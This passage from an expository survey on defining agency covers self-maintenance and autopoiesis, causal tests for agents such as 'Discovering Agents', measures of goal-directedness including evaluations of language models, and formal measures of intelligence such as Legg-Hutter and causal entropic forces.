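Negative entropy is a convenient measure of existence because physicists can relate it to heat and work. It also reflects how rare living states are. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living *E. coli*. A system whose probability is spread over a large share of its possible states would almost certainly be dead, so survival requires low entropy.

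Low entropy does not guarantee that a system survives, however. Freezing an animal solid lowers its entropy and kills it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can also have low entropy without keeping its identity, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. The probability that the system is still in one of its viable states might be a better measure, but nobody can list those states for a real bacterium. Distance from thermodynamic equilibrium is another candidate, but it may be undefined for a system between a hot source and a cold one.

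The foraging studies avoid this problem by using lifetime or survival rate, which works because the researchers decided in advance what counts as death. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that it is less arbitrary than an ordinary goal because it applies to any physical system and because a system must usually exist to achieve anything else. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) later loosened the restriction to existence, defining semantic information as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". This definition is useful to an engineer, but it would also cover the information a thermostat needs to keep somebody else's room warm, so the goal no longer has to be found in the system itself.

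### Systems that make their own parts

The organisational version starts from the idea that organisms are autopoietic, or self-producing, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela put forward in the 1970s. A cell's chemical reactions make the components that those same reactions need. For example, enzymes help make lipids, the lipids form the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work.

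Later biologists describe this as closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process while staying mostly unchanged, as an enzyme does when it speeds up a reaction. The enzyme eventually breaks down, and the cell has to use other constraints to replace it. A system whose constraints depend on one another for replacement is closed in this sense, even though matter and energy still flow through it. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had a similar idea, "closure to efficient causation", in which the system itself makes and maintains whatever brings about its transformations.

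Closure requires much more than feedback. The loop between a thermostat and its room doesn't make the thermostat's wires or repair the heater. A factory made the wires and the heater, and they would last for years with the power off. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson) uses the thermostat to argue that a recurring loop of processes is not enough for closure.

### Three conditions for agency

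Closure describes how a system stays alive, but not how it acts. Barandiaran and colleagues build a definition of agency on closure. They start from ordinary usage, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms, and extract three conditions for agency.

The first is individuality, which means that the system must separate itself from its surroundings without an observer drawing the line. Barandiaran and colleagues define it as a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to die out in isolation. The pens, papers and lamp on a desk, by contrast, form a system only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

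The second is asymmetry of interaction, which means that the system must be a source of activity. Supplying the energy is not a good test of this, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and steers with tiny movements. Nor are statistics, because someone diving from a cliff and someone falling from it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues write the mutual influence of the system S and the environment E as

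dS/dt = F(S,E) and dE/dt = G(S,E)

under a set of background conditions. These equations treat the two sides alike. An agent breaks the symmetry by sometimes changing one of the background conditions itself. The diver's legs do this at the cliff's edge, when they turn an interaction with solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this account is incomplete.

The third is normativity. The system must regulate its interaction according to a standard of its own, which it can fail to meet. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of physics. A cell, however, has to keep replacing its parts or it dies. Barandiaran and colleagues call this precariousness, and argue that it gives the cell something it ought to do for its own sake.

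Their examples show why they want all three:

| Interaction | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell with water passively entering or leaving | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
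| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person with a tremor is an agent in other respects, but the tremor is not an action. Under the full definition, a system is therefore an agent with respect to a particular way of interacting with its environment. It must change that interaction in a way that helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system.

### More demanding accounts

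Other theorists think that agency takes more than this. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, want to show that a whole organism can cause its actions, which many philosophers doubt. A sceptic may attribute all the causal work to the smallest physical constituents, to one component such as a group of neurons, or to the environment. To answer all three challenges, Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria:

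1. thermodynamic autonomy: the system stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings
2. persistence
3. endogenous activity: the system starts some of its activity itself
4. holistic integration: its parts work as a whole
5. low-level indeterminacy: the smallest-scale details do not fully settle what happens
6. multiple realisability: different small-scale details can produce the same larger pattern
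7. historicity: the system's past helps to explain what it does
8. agent-level normativity: there are standards that apply to the system as a whole

They treat each criterion as necessary, but as a matter of degree. Self-maintenance supports several of them. A cell's membrane shields it from many outside events, and its receptors can pass on a chemical signal without letting the chemical through. The organism's pattern of activity lasts while its atoms are replaced, so it is hard to attribute its behaviour to any fixed set of atoms. Organisms are also active without any stimulus. In brain imaging, the activity specific to a task typically amounts to only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas.

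The fifth criterion has little to do with self-maintenance. Taken strictly, it would rule out agents in any deterministic universe, including the cellular automata in which Biehl looked for them, no matter how well a pattern repaired itself. Someone who thinks agency is compatible with determinism has no reason to accept this criterion and can still accept most of the others.

*A Matter of Time* adds a different requirement, anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that the word "agency" often covers properties that can come apart:

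- Autonomy is the regeneration of a system's own constraints.
- Goal-directedness is a tendency to maintain the conditions for its survival.
- Agency is the adjustment of its interaction with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness is the ability to remake the variables, sensors, means of acting and norms on which its future survival depends.

A model of a cell that makes and assembles its own components can show how autonomy differs from agency. The model also contains a chain from external signals to internal signals to responses. If this chain is removed, the system is still autonomous because it can rebuild itself, but it is not an agent because it can't adjust to its surroundings.

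The anticipation they have in mind doesn't require a separate predictor. Each constraint in the cell acts on one timescale and needs replacing on another, and traces of past events influence what the cell does before a disturbance is over. *E. coli* seems to anticipate in this modest sense, because its record of recent food concentrations lets it change direction long before it starves.

López-Díaz and Gershenson class Barandiaran and colleagues with theorists who identify agency with adaptive stability, and object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats can be stable too. This criticism is a little unfair, since the three conditions already require a system's norms to come from its own organisation. The two groups actually disagree about whether an agent must anticipate harmful trends as well as correct them.

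### Goals other than survival

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Information about the intruder therefore has a negative viability value for the individual bee, just as information about food does for the mutant bacterium, even though the bee is not malfunctioning when it stings.

One reply is to treat the colony as the system, since a colony survives better if its members attack intruders. This works less well for a person who dies to save a stranger, because the two need not belong to any larger self-maintaining unit. A theory that derives norms from evolutionary history can explain the bee more directly, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a definition that depends only on how a system works now.

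Barandiaran and colleagues reply with a broader account, in which life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The self-sustaining processes might also be habits, patterns of brain activity or social practices, each with its own norms. For example, a pianist's skill lasts only if the pianist keeps playing, so a month without practice threatens the skill but not the pianist's life. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which applies the same three conditions to large language models, also allows that mental or sensorimotor life can ground agency.

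This allows for art, friendship and self-sacrifice, but also for surprising candidates for agency, such as addiction. An addiction sustains itself partly by changing what a person seeks out, often harming the person's health. If habits can have norms of their own, it is hard to see why the addiction would not be a second agent inside the person. Barandiaran and colleagues might accept this, since they expect autonomous systems to overlap and nest inside one another.

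A more modest reply is to distinguish what makes something an agent from what it aims at on a given occasion. Bees are agents because most of what they do keeps them alive, and once they are agents, some of their actions can have other aims. Self-sacrifice then refutes only the claim that survival is every agent's only goal. But the theory no longer explains where the other aims come from, and these include most of the goals that people care about.

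### Machines that do not maintain themselves

A self-driving car can plan a route, avoid pedestrians and recover from mistakes, but does not replace its worn tyres. If it is an agent, agency does not require self-maintenance. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats persistence and the capacity to act as separate ingredients, noting that many controlled systems can act without maintaining themselves and that many living systems persist without much control over their future.

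Barandiaran and colleagues would answer that such a machine gets its goals from someone else. People usually call a robot an agent because its parts hold together mechanically and because it does well by criteria that its designer or an observer finds useful. Without those people, there would be no fact about whether it was succeeding. Critics can respond that a system can pursue a goal wherever the goal came from. A child can act on a goal learned from its parents, and Barandiaran and colleagues themselves allow that individuals can internalise social norms. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that failing to meet such a norm affects the person, for example by damaging their social identity, whereas missing a turning does not affect the car.

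Learning machines make the contrast less sharp. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, captures an important aspect of normativity, because evaluation is part of the program's continuing interaction with its environment. This evaluation affects what the program becomes but usually not whether it continues to exist, and the designer normally chooses the rewards.

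The two versions of the view can classify a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger differently. If viability means having charge in the battery, information about the charger's location has a high value, and the robot has semantic information. If viability means low entropy, the value is small, because a robot with a flat battery is still intact and highly ordered. The organisational version excludes the robot under either definition, because charging its battery doesn't rebuild its motor or wheels.

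The theorists also disagree about whether any machine could qualify. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) follows Rosen in holding that no mechanism organised from outside can reproduce the closure of living things. *A Matter of Time* treats closure as independent of the material, so a non-living synthetic system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints and had the right kind of norms and anticipation. The second position fits the argument better. If the condition is that a system produces and repairs itself, a machine that did so would meet it whatever it was made of, even if engineers had assembled the first one.

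### From persistence to norms

A bacterium will die if it finds no food. To say that it ought to find food, or that it fails if it does not, is a further claim. Nobody thinks a sandcastle ought to stay wet just because it will collapse if it dries out.

Holders of the view reply that a sandcastle does nothing to keep itself in existence. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, argued that purpose enters when a thing's continued identity depends on what it does and not on inertia. But a candle flame also depends on its own activity, because it melts and vaporises the wax it burns and draws in the air it needs. The philosopher Mark Bickhard therefore distinguished systems that contribute to their own maintenance, like the flame, from systems that can also switch between different ways of doing so. A bacterium, for example, changes direction when its food runs low,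 while a flame can't do anything different when it is running out of wax.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who helped propose the three conditions, had earlier noticed a related gap in the original theory of autopoiesis. A cell either produces itself or does not, and a hungry cell still does. Autopoiesis alone therefore distinguishes life from death, but not better from worse states of a living cell. Di Paolo added adaptivity, the capacity to detect a trend towards breakdown and counteract it.

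With this addition, the norm comes from persistence and regulation together, and a critic can ask what persistence contributes. The mutant bacterium regulates its movement very well, but towards places without food. Why should we judge it by its survival and not by the target it pursues? The best answer is that the mutant's metabolism builds and powers its receptors and motors. When these parts move the bacterium away from food, they undermine the process that produces them. This conflict between two parts of the bacterium would exist even if nobody were there to judge it.

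This gives a clear sense in which the mutant's behaviour is bad for it. It is less clear that the mutant therefore has a reason to behave differently, and a scientific theory of agency may not need to show that it does. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) defines norms more modestly, as limits on viability that cause a system to reorganise itself when it crosses them. Researchers can test for such norms without deciding whether anything ought to survive.

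### Self-maintenance in the four cases

Both versions exclude the rock. Its information about its surroundings makes no difference to how long it lasts, and Potter and Mitchell point out that it persists passively, because it is hard and chemically inert, whereas living things persist through constant activity. This is an advantage over theories based on boundaries and integration, which do not easily exclude rocks.

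On this view, the thermostat, the control theorists' starting example, is not an agent either. Scrambling the match between its state and the room's temperature would make the room uncomfortable, but the thermostat would last about as long. It also fails the condition of individuality, because its parts don't produce or repair one another.

A hurricane comes closer, since its winds and the supply of heat and moisture that drives them would each die down without the other. It therefore arguably meets the condition of individuality, and it is certainly precarious. Sowinski and colleagues note that hurricanes and cells are both driven systems far from equilibrium, though only cells count as agents, and suggest that the accumulation of semantic information might explain the difference. The organisational version explains the difference by the hurricane's lack of adaptive regulation. A hurricane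 does change the conditions it depends on, but often for the worse. Its winds stir up cold water from below, which weakens it, and it cannot detect the problem and move to warmer water.

The bacterium is the model case because it makes its own parts, acts on its surroundings and depends on the results. The mutant's information has a negative value, so the quantitative version does separate the two strains if it uses the information's value rather than its amount. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the mutant may still be an agent in other ways, for example when it pumps ions across its membrane, but that its swimming does not qualify because it does not help to maintain the bacterium.

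If a behaviour has to help maintain the system to count as agency, it is unclear how an agent could ever act and fail. A normal bacterium that swims towards a harmless-looking poison is surely still an agent making a mistake. The definition can allow for this if it requires the behaviour to help in general rather than every time. The normal bacterium's swimming then counts as agency because it usually leads to food. The mutant's swimming still doesn't count, but only in places where food is good for bacteria. If the food were contaminated, the mutant's swimming would count instead, even though its loop would be the same.

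## Agents as systems that adapt to the consequences of their actions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a person would stop eating a favourite food if they heard it was poisoned. A bacterium would probably go on swimming towards its food even if the food became poisonous, in which case it would not count as an agent.

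The idea that agents adapt to the consequences of their actions draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described agents as systems "moved by reasons". A firm chooses a price because it expects that price to be the most profitable, and it would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

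### From events to mechanisms

The control theorist's loop connects events, such as a drop in temperature and the heater switching on. Kenton and colleagues study the rules that connect those events. Their object-level variables describe what happens, such as the room's temperature or the heater's output. Each has one mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its direct causes. The heater's output depends on the temperature through the thermostat's switching rule, and the temperature depends on the output through the heater's power and the room's insulation. They test for agency by checking whether changing one mechanism changes another.

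Physical mechanisms are usually independent of one another. Air gets colder with altitude according to the same law in flat countries and mountainous ones. Many causal inference methods assume this independence everywhere, but Kenton and colleagues point out that it fails where there are agents. For example, a firm's pricing rule depends on how customers respond to prices.

This dependence runs opposite to the events. The price affects sales, but the pricing rule depends on how sales respond to price. Mechanisms can also depend on each other in a circle, as when two competing firms each set their prices based on the other's pricing rule.

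### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go right or left, but the floor is icy, so it moves as it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there:

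pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. Moving the cheese reverses this, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way:

| Moves as chosen (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Right succeeds | Left succeeds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
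| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The object-level variables are the mouse's choice, its new position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the ice and the placement of the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the changes will switch sides as shown in the table, so its policy depends on both other mechanisms.

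The first of the paper's three algorithms finds these dependences by experiment. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. The experimenter records each response as an arrow in a graph.

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only because of the cheese. To separate goals from means, the algorithm marks an arrow from an outcome's mechanism to a policy as "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

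- The policy still responds when the outcome no longer affects anything else.
- The policy stops responding when the action no longer affects anything.

The arrow from the cheese's placement is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, and a mouse whose choices did not affect its position would have no reason to care where the cheese was. The arrow from the ice fails the first condition because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

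The second algorithm identifies the agents from this graph. It classifies a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a goal if a terminal arrow starts at its mechanism. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The third algorithm does the reverse, producing the graph of mechanisms from a graph of decisions and goals.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms give the right answer under certain assumptions. The agents must always make the best available choice and break ties in a fixed way. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, and the agents must be able to respond to the change. Only the mechanisms of decisions may receive terminal arrows. The theorem therefore shows that the method recovers the agents in a world already known to consist of ideal agents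 and ordinary mechanisms, but not that everything with a terminal arrow is an agent.

Another assumption rules out separate agents that share a goal. If a person and a robot are both trying to satisfy the person's preferences, the method counts them as one agent.

### The rock, the thermostat and the trained policy

The rock in the pipe fails the test because its size doesn't respond to the width of the pipe. Kenton and colleagues consider this an advantage over definitions based only on what a system actually does, which may count the rock as an agent because it behaves exactly as it would if it had a goal. They also think their account identifies which part of a system is the agent more clearly than Flint's account of optimising systems does.

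The thermostat fails too, although it is the standard example of feedback control. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. But if the designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

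Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. After training, the program's policy is fixed, so it would not change if its actions began to have different effects. Training the program again in the new conditions would produce a different policy, so the training process passes the test. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

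### Which variables are mechanisms?

The method in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to specify in advance which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the paper never defines the term. One can model a mouse looking for cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only if the model includes them.

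Kenton and colleagues have a partial answer, which derives the mechanisms from repetition. Imagine a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines:

1. In round one, the gambler's policy determines which machine to play. That choice and the machines' payout rates determine the reward.
2. The gambler learns from this, so the policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one.
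3. Leave the choice and reward in round one out of the graph. An arrow now runs directly from the payout rates in round one to the policy in round two.
4. Merge the two rounds. The result is an arrow from the payout rates to the policy.

A mechanism is then something that persists from round to round, and intervening on it means making a change that lasts long enough for the gambler to learn from it. Changing the reward in a single round is an object-level intervention. The derivation also shows that an arrow between mechanisms can summarize an ordinary causal loop, in which the gambler's choices affect the rewards and the rewards affect later choices. The test still requires a loop, but the loop must change the policy itself.

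This works for repeated situations, once someone has chosen the object-level variables. It is harder to apply to a person who hears news halfway through a round and immediately changes policy.

### What counts as being aware of a change?

An agent can't be expected to adapt to a change it doesn't know about, so Kenton and colleagues require it to be aware of the change. They suggest that a mouse could become aware through repeated trials, and that an experimenter could tell a person. They don't give a general definition of awareness. If the cheese moves and the mouse still goes right, it might not be pursuing the cheese, or it might not have noticed the move. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations without a separate test of awareness.

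A loose standard of awareness also counts too many systems as agents. An engineer could "inform" the thermostat about the altered heater by rewiring the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room is too warm. The definition has to distinguish giving a system information from rebuilding it.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this more precise. The policy receives a description of the change as an extra input, and the agent cannot retrain. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to make good decisions without first experimenting on the patients.

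### Agency in the creation process

A chair together with its designers passes, just as the thermostat and its designers do, because designers would have made chairs differently if human knees bent the other way. This combined system contains people, who would pass anyway, so we learn little about the chair from this result.

Evolution raises a similar problem without involving a designer. People pull their hands away from hot objects by reflex. If pulling away had usually harmed our ancestors, we would probably have a different reflex. The reflex and the evolutionary process that produced it therefore meet this definition of an agent when taken together, but few people would call that process an agent.

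One response is to treat adaptation as a matter of degree. In an online essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues adopt Dennett's distinction between adapting by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. When it gets colder, a person puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. MacDermott and colleagues propose specifying the timescale of each change and measuring how quickly and how well the system adapts to it. A thermostat alone would score zero for adapting to the altered heater, while its manufacturer might adapt within a year. Measuring adaptation this way is more informative, but it gives up the sharp line that the original algorithms draw between agents and other things.

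### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no test with a score that needs no mechanism variables. To calculate it, one chooses a possible goal and, for each level of success at that goal, finds the most random policy that achieves that level. The score is how much better than random guessing the best of these policies predicts the system's actions.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor also gives that action a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the score is

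0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always avoids it both get the maximum score, ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the goal predicts their behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that the mouse that avoids the cheese could instead be given a negative score.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of agency. In a simulated grid, enlarging the target from one square to four lowered the best policy's score from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could reach the target by accident.

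Unlike the original test, the score has the weakness of depending on the conditions the system happens to be in. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that turns right out of habit gets the full 0.69. The ordinary thermostat should also score well, since the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C predicts what it does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring the score under interventions as well, which would bring back the question of how the system responds when its actions have different effects.

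A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, whose heights it can measure only imprecisely. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best two of five average 17.5 cm. A model that could find the best two but averaged 16.5 cm would score 0.6, because it gained 1.5 cm of the possible 2.5 cm over random choice. Most of the models tested, which were current in early 2025, scored below 1. They often took fewer measurements when building a tower than when measuring a block was their only task. The formula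 takes the goal as given, so it measures how hard a system tries to reach that goal but can't be used to identify the goal.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or anything that relieves hunger. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but one can always describe the goal in finer detail. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that choose at the same moment, each taking account of what the other will do. Each choice then depends on the other, and standard causal diagrams can't represent such a cycle. Kenton and colleagues can put the cycle among the mechanisms, but only by assuming that both mice play optimally.

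### Adapting without retraining

Many current AI systems adapt to new information while their internal settings stay fixed. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a series of small text-based mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This comparison is close to the test for separating goals from means, and the result suggests that the model treated the key mainly as a means.

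The model adapted only partially. Without the door, 75% of its mistaken moves still went towards the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs.

Whether the model changed its policy depends on what we call the policy. If it is the complete rule that turns any text into a move, then it was the same in every maze, and the missing door was just a different input. The model fails by that standard, but so would a person, because a complete rule for how someone's brain would respond to every possible series of experiences wouldn't change when that person learned something new. It is fairer to treat information about how the world works as a separate input, as Richens and Everitt do, and check whether the system's responses to its other inputs change appropriately. Language models can then pass this test for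 some changes, while a program that cannot receive the information fails.

It can be easy to pass the test for a single change in the consequences of a system's actions. An ordinary thermostat fails, but one with only a few extra parts could check whether the room warms up when the heater is on, and reverse its switching rule if it doesn't.

Adapting to many changes is much harder. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all environments, an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A simplified version of the mouse's world, with no ice, shows how the proof works. Suppose an experimenter announces that the cheese will go on the left with probability m, and otherwise wherever it usually goes. It will then be on the right with probability 0.9(1 − m). A mouse that always makes the best choice switches from right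 to left when this probability drops below 0.5, at m = 4/9. Someone who found this switching point could calculate the original 0.9 from it, so the mouse's policy must contain that information. With enough switching points, one can reconstruct all the causal relations that affect the agent's success.

Richens and Everitt present this as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem. It also differs from older results in decision theory, which show that one can describe a rational agent as having beliefs and preferences. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that one may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to a policy that chooses at random and has learned nothing about the world. But the causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem need not be a separate part of the agent, since the proof shows only that someone could extract it from the policy. The theorem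 also doesn't cover decisions that affect success by changing the environment, which include most of what animals and robots do, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them.

### The hurricane and the bacterium

A hurricane fails the test. If its winds began to cut off its supply of heat, the storm would weaken as a direct physical effect, but the rules that relate its winds to the ocean's heat and moisture would stay the same. Including whatever created the hurricane doesn't change the result, because no designer chose those rules and storms don't inherit them from earlier storms that lasted longer.

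The bacterium is more like the thermostat. *E. coli* adjusts its sensitivity to a chemical based on the chemical's background level, but not on whether the chemical benefits it. If a familiar food became poisonous, strains that swam away from it would leave more descendants, so the population's policy would change over many generations. So a single bacterium probably fails the test for this change, while a bacterium considered together with its evolution passes. The Causal Incentives Working Group's essay lists bacteria among goal-directed agents, which fits its view that evolution is one way of adapting.

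Including evolution also separates the normal bacterium from the mutant that swims away from food. Normal bacteria swim as they do because this led their ancestors to food, and they would probably swim differently if it had led them to poison. The mutant swims away because of a chance mutation, which could have happened whatever the consequences. But this difference lies in the past. If selection had produced one bacterium and a chance mutation had produced a physically identical one, someone who knew everything about how they work now could not tell which one's swimming counted as agency.

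## Physical measures of intelligence

An agent can pursue its goal well or badly, and the best-known formal definition of intelligence measures how well it does while ignoring how it works. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best guess is one if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would notice biased coins and change the guess. The agent's overall score is

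Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(μ)) V(π,μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π,μ) is the expected reward of policy π in μ, with later rewards discounted, and ℓ(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

The agent can be anything that turns a history of observations into actions, including a person pressing buttons. A table listing the right action for every possible history would score as highly as a brain that worked out those actions. The measure therefore applies equally to people, animals and machines, but their physical organisation has no effect on the score.

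The definition's main weakness is its weights, which depend on program length and therefore on the programming language, or more formally on the "universal machine" that runs the program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any computable policy, some choice of machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Their method gives a large weight to an environment that stops all rewards as soon as an agent departs from that policy. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the obvious way to define a "natural" machine, which might remove this subjectivity, relies on a second machine that somebody also has to choose. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing performance across many environments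 but rejects the preference for simple ones. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), that preference means that environments with programs of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments need longer programs.

### Keeping options open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical account that needs no reward. They suggested that adaptive behaviour could come from a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures. For a system now in state X, the uncertainty about its path over the next τ seconds is

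S(X,τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the sum, strictly an integral, runs over all possible paths. The force is

F = T ∇S(X,τ)

where ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest and T sets the strength of the force. Only T and τ are free parameters.

Suppose a particle moves one square left or right at each step along a row of five squares, and can't leave the row. The number of possible two-step paths from each square, in order, is 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. If the paths from each square are equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits in the middle and one bit at each end, so the force pushes the particle towards the middle.

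Wissner-Gross and Freer found the same behaviour when they simulated a particle in a box. In a simulation of a cart with a hanging pole, the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. In a third simulation, a large disc knocked a small one into a narrow tube, which freed another disc that the large one couldn't reach. They compared this to an animal using a tool. In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at the same time, which brought a third disc within reach. These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and τ was long enough. For the pole, τ had to exceed the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle.

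The physicist Hilbert Kappen doubted that the formula could produce the simpler results. Kappen (2013) showed in *Comment* that if time passes in steps and the random disturbances are the same everywhere, every starting state has the same path entropy, and the force is zero. In the row of squares, nothing pushes the particle towards the middle if a particle at the end stays where it is whenever its next step would take it into the wall. The particle then has two equally likely outcomes at every step from every square, so all five squares score two bits. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not the particle or pole results.

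Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in The New Yorker in 2013, objected that real carts don't balance poles by themselves and that a gas particle is equally likely to be anywhere in its box. The science writer Philip Ball replied that physicists often learn from asking what would happen under invented laws, though in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) he found the promotional claims for the work exaggerated. If no such force exists in nature, something has to calculate it. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents might calculate it by sampling possible futures from a learned model of their world. Much of the agent's intelligence could then lie in learning the model.

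A more basic objection is that solving a problem often means giving up options. Marcus and Davis point out that apes offered a grape or a cucumber take the grape instead of waiting to keep both options open, and that getting married restricts a person's options but isn't unintelligent. A chess player who wanted as many future moves as possible would avoid checkmate, because it ends the game. A defender could count the options that winning opens up outside the game, such as ways to spend the prize money, but someone who can choose which futures to count separately for each case can make almost any behaviour fit. Marcus and Davis note that the tool simulation was set up so that the large disc had the most options when it could touch the disc that stood for food.

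### Savings over blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure intelligence by how much effort a system saves compared with a blind search. They first specify a "problem space", which consists of the possible states, the moves between them, the forbidden moves, a way of evaluating states, and how far ahead the system can look. Their measure is

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost to the system)

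A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means it is ten times as efficient.

One of their cases is an amoeba that follows a chemical gradient to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length, in about 100 seconds. An amoeba moving at random has a diffusion coefficient D of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, and they estimate its search time as the distance squared divided by D. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so the amoeba following the gradient is 150 to 200 times as efficient and K is about 2.2 to 2.3. Another standard formula divides by 2D instead, which lowers K by only 0.3.

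Other choices of baseline change K more, even though the amoeba's own journey stays the same. The estimate is roughly the time a random walker needs to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, but the amoeba has to find one particular patch. In a round dish 2 millimetres across, with a patch 20 micrometres across at the centre, the average blind search would take about two million seconds and K would be about 4.3. In an unlimited flat dish, the average search time would be infinite.

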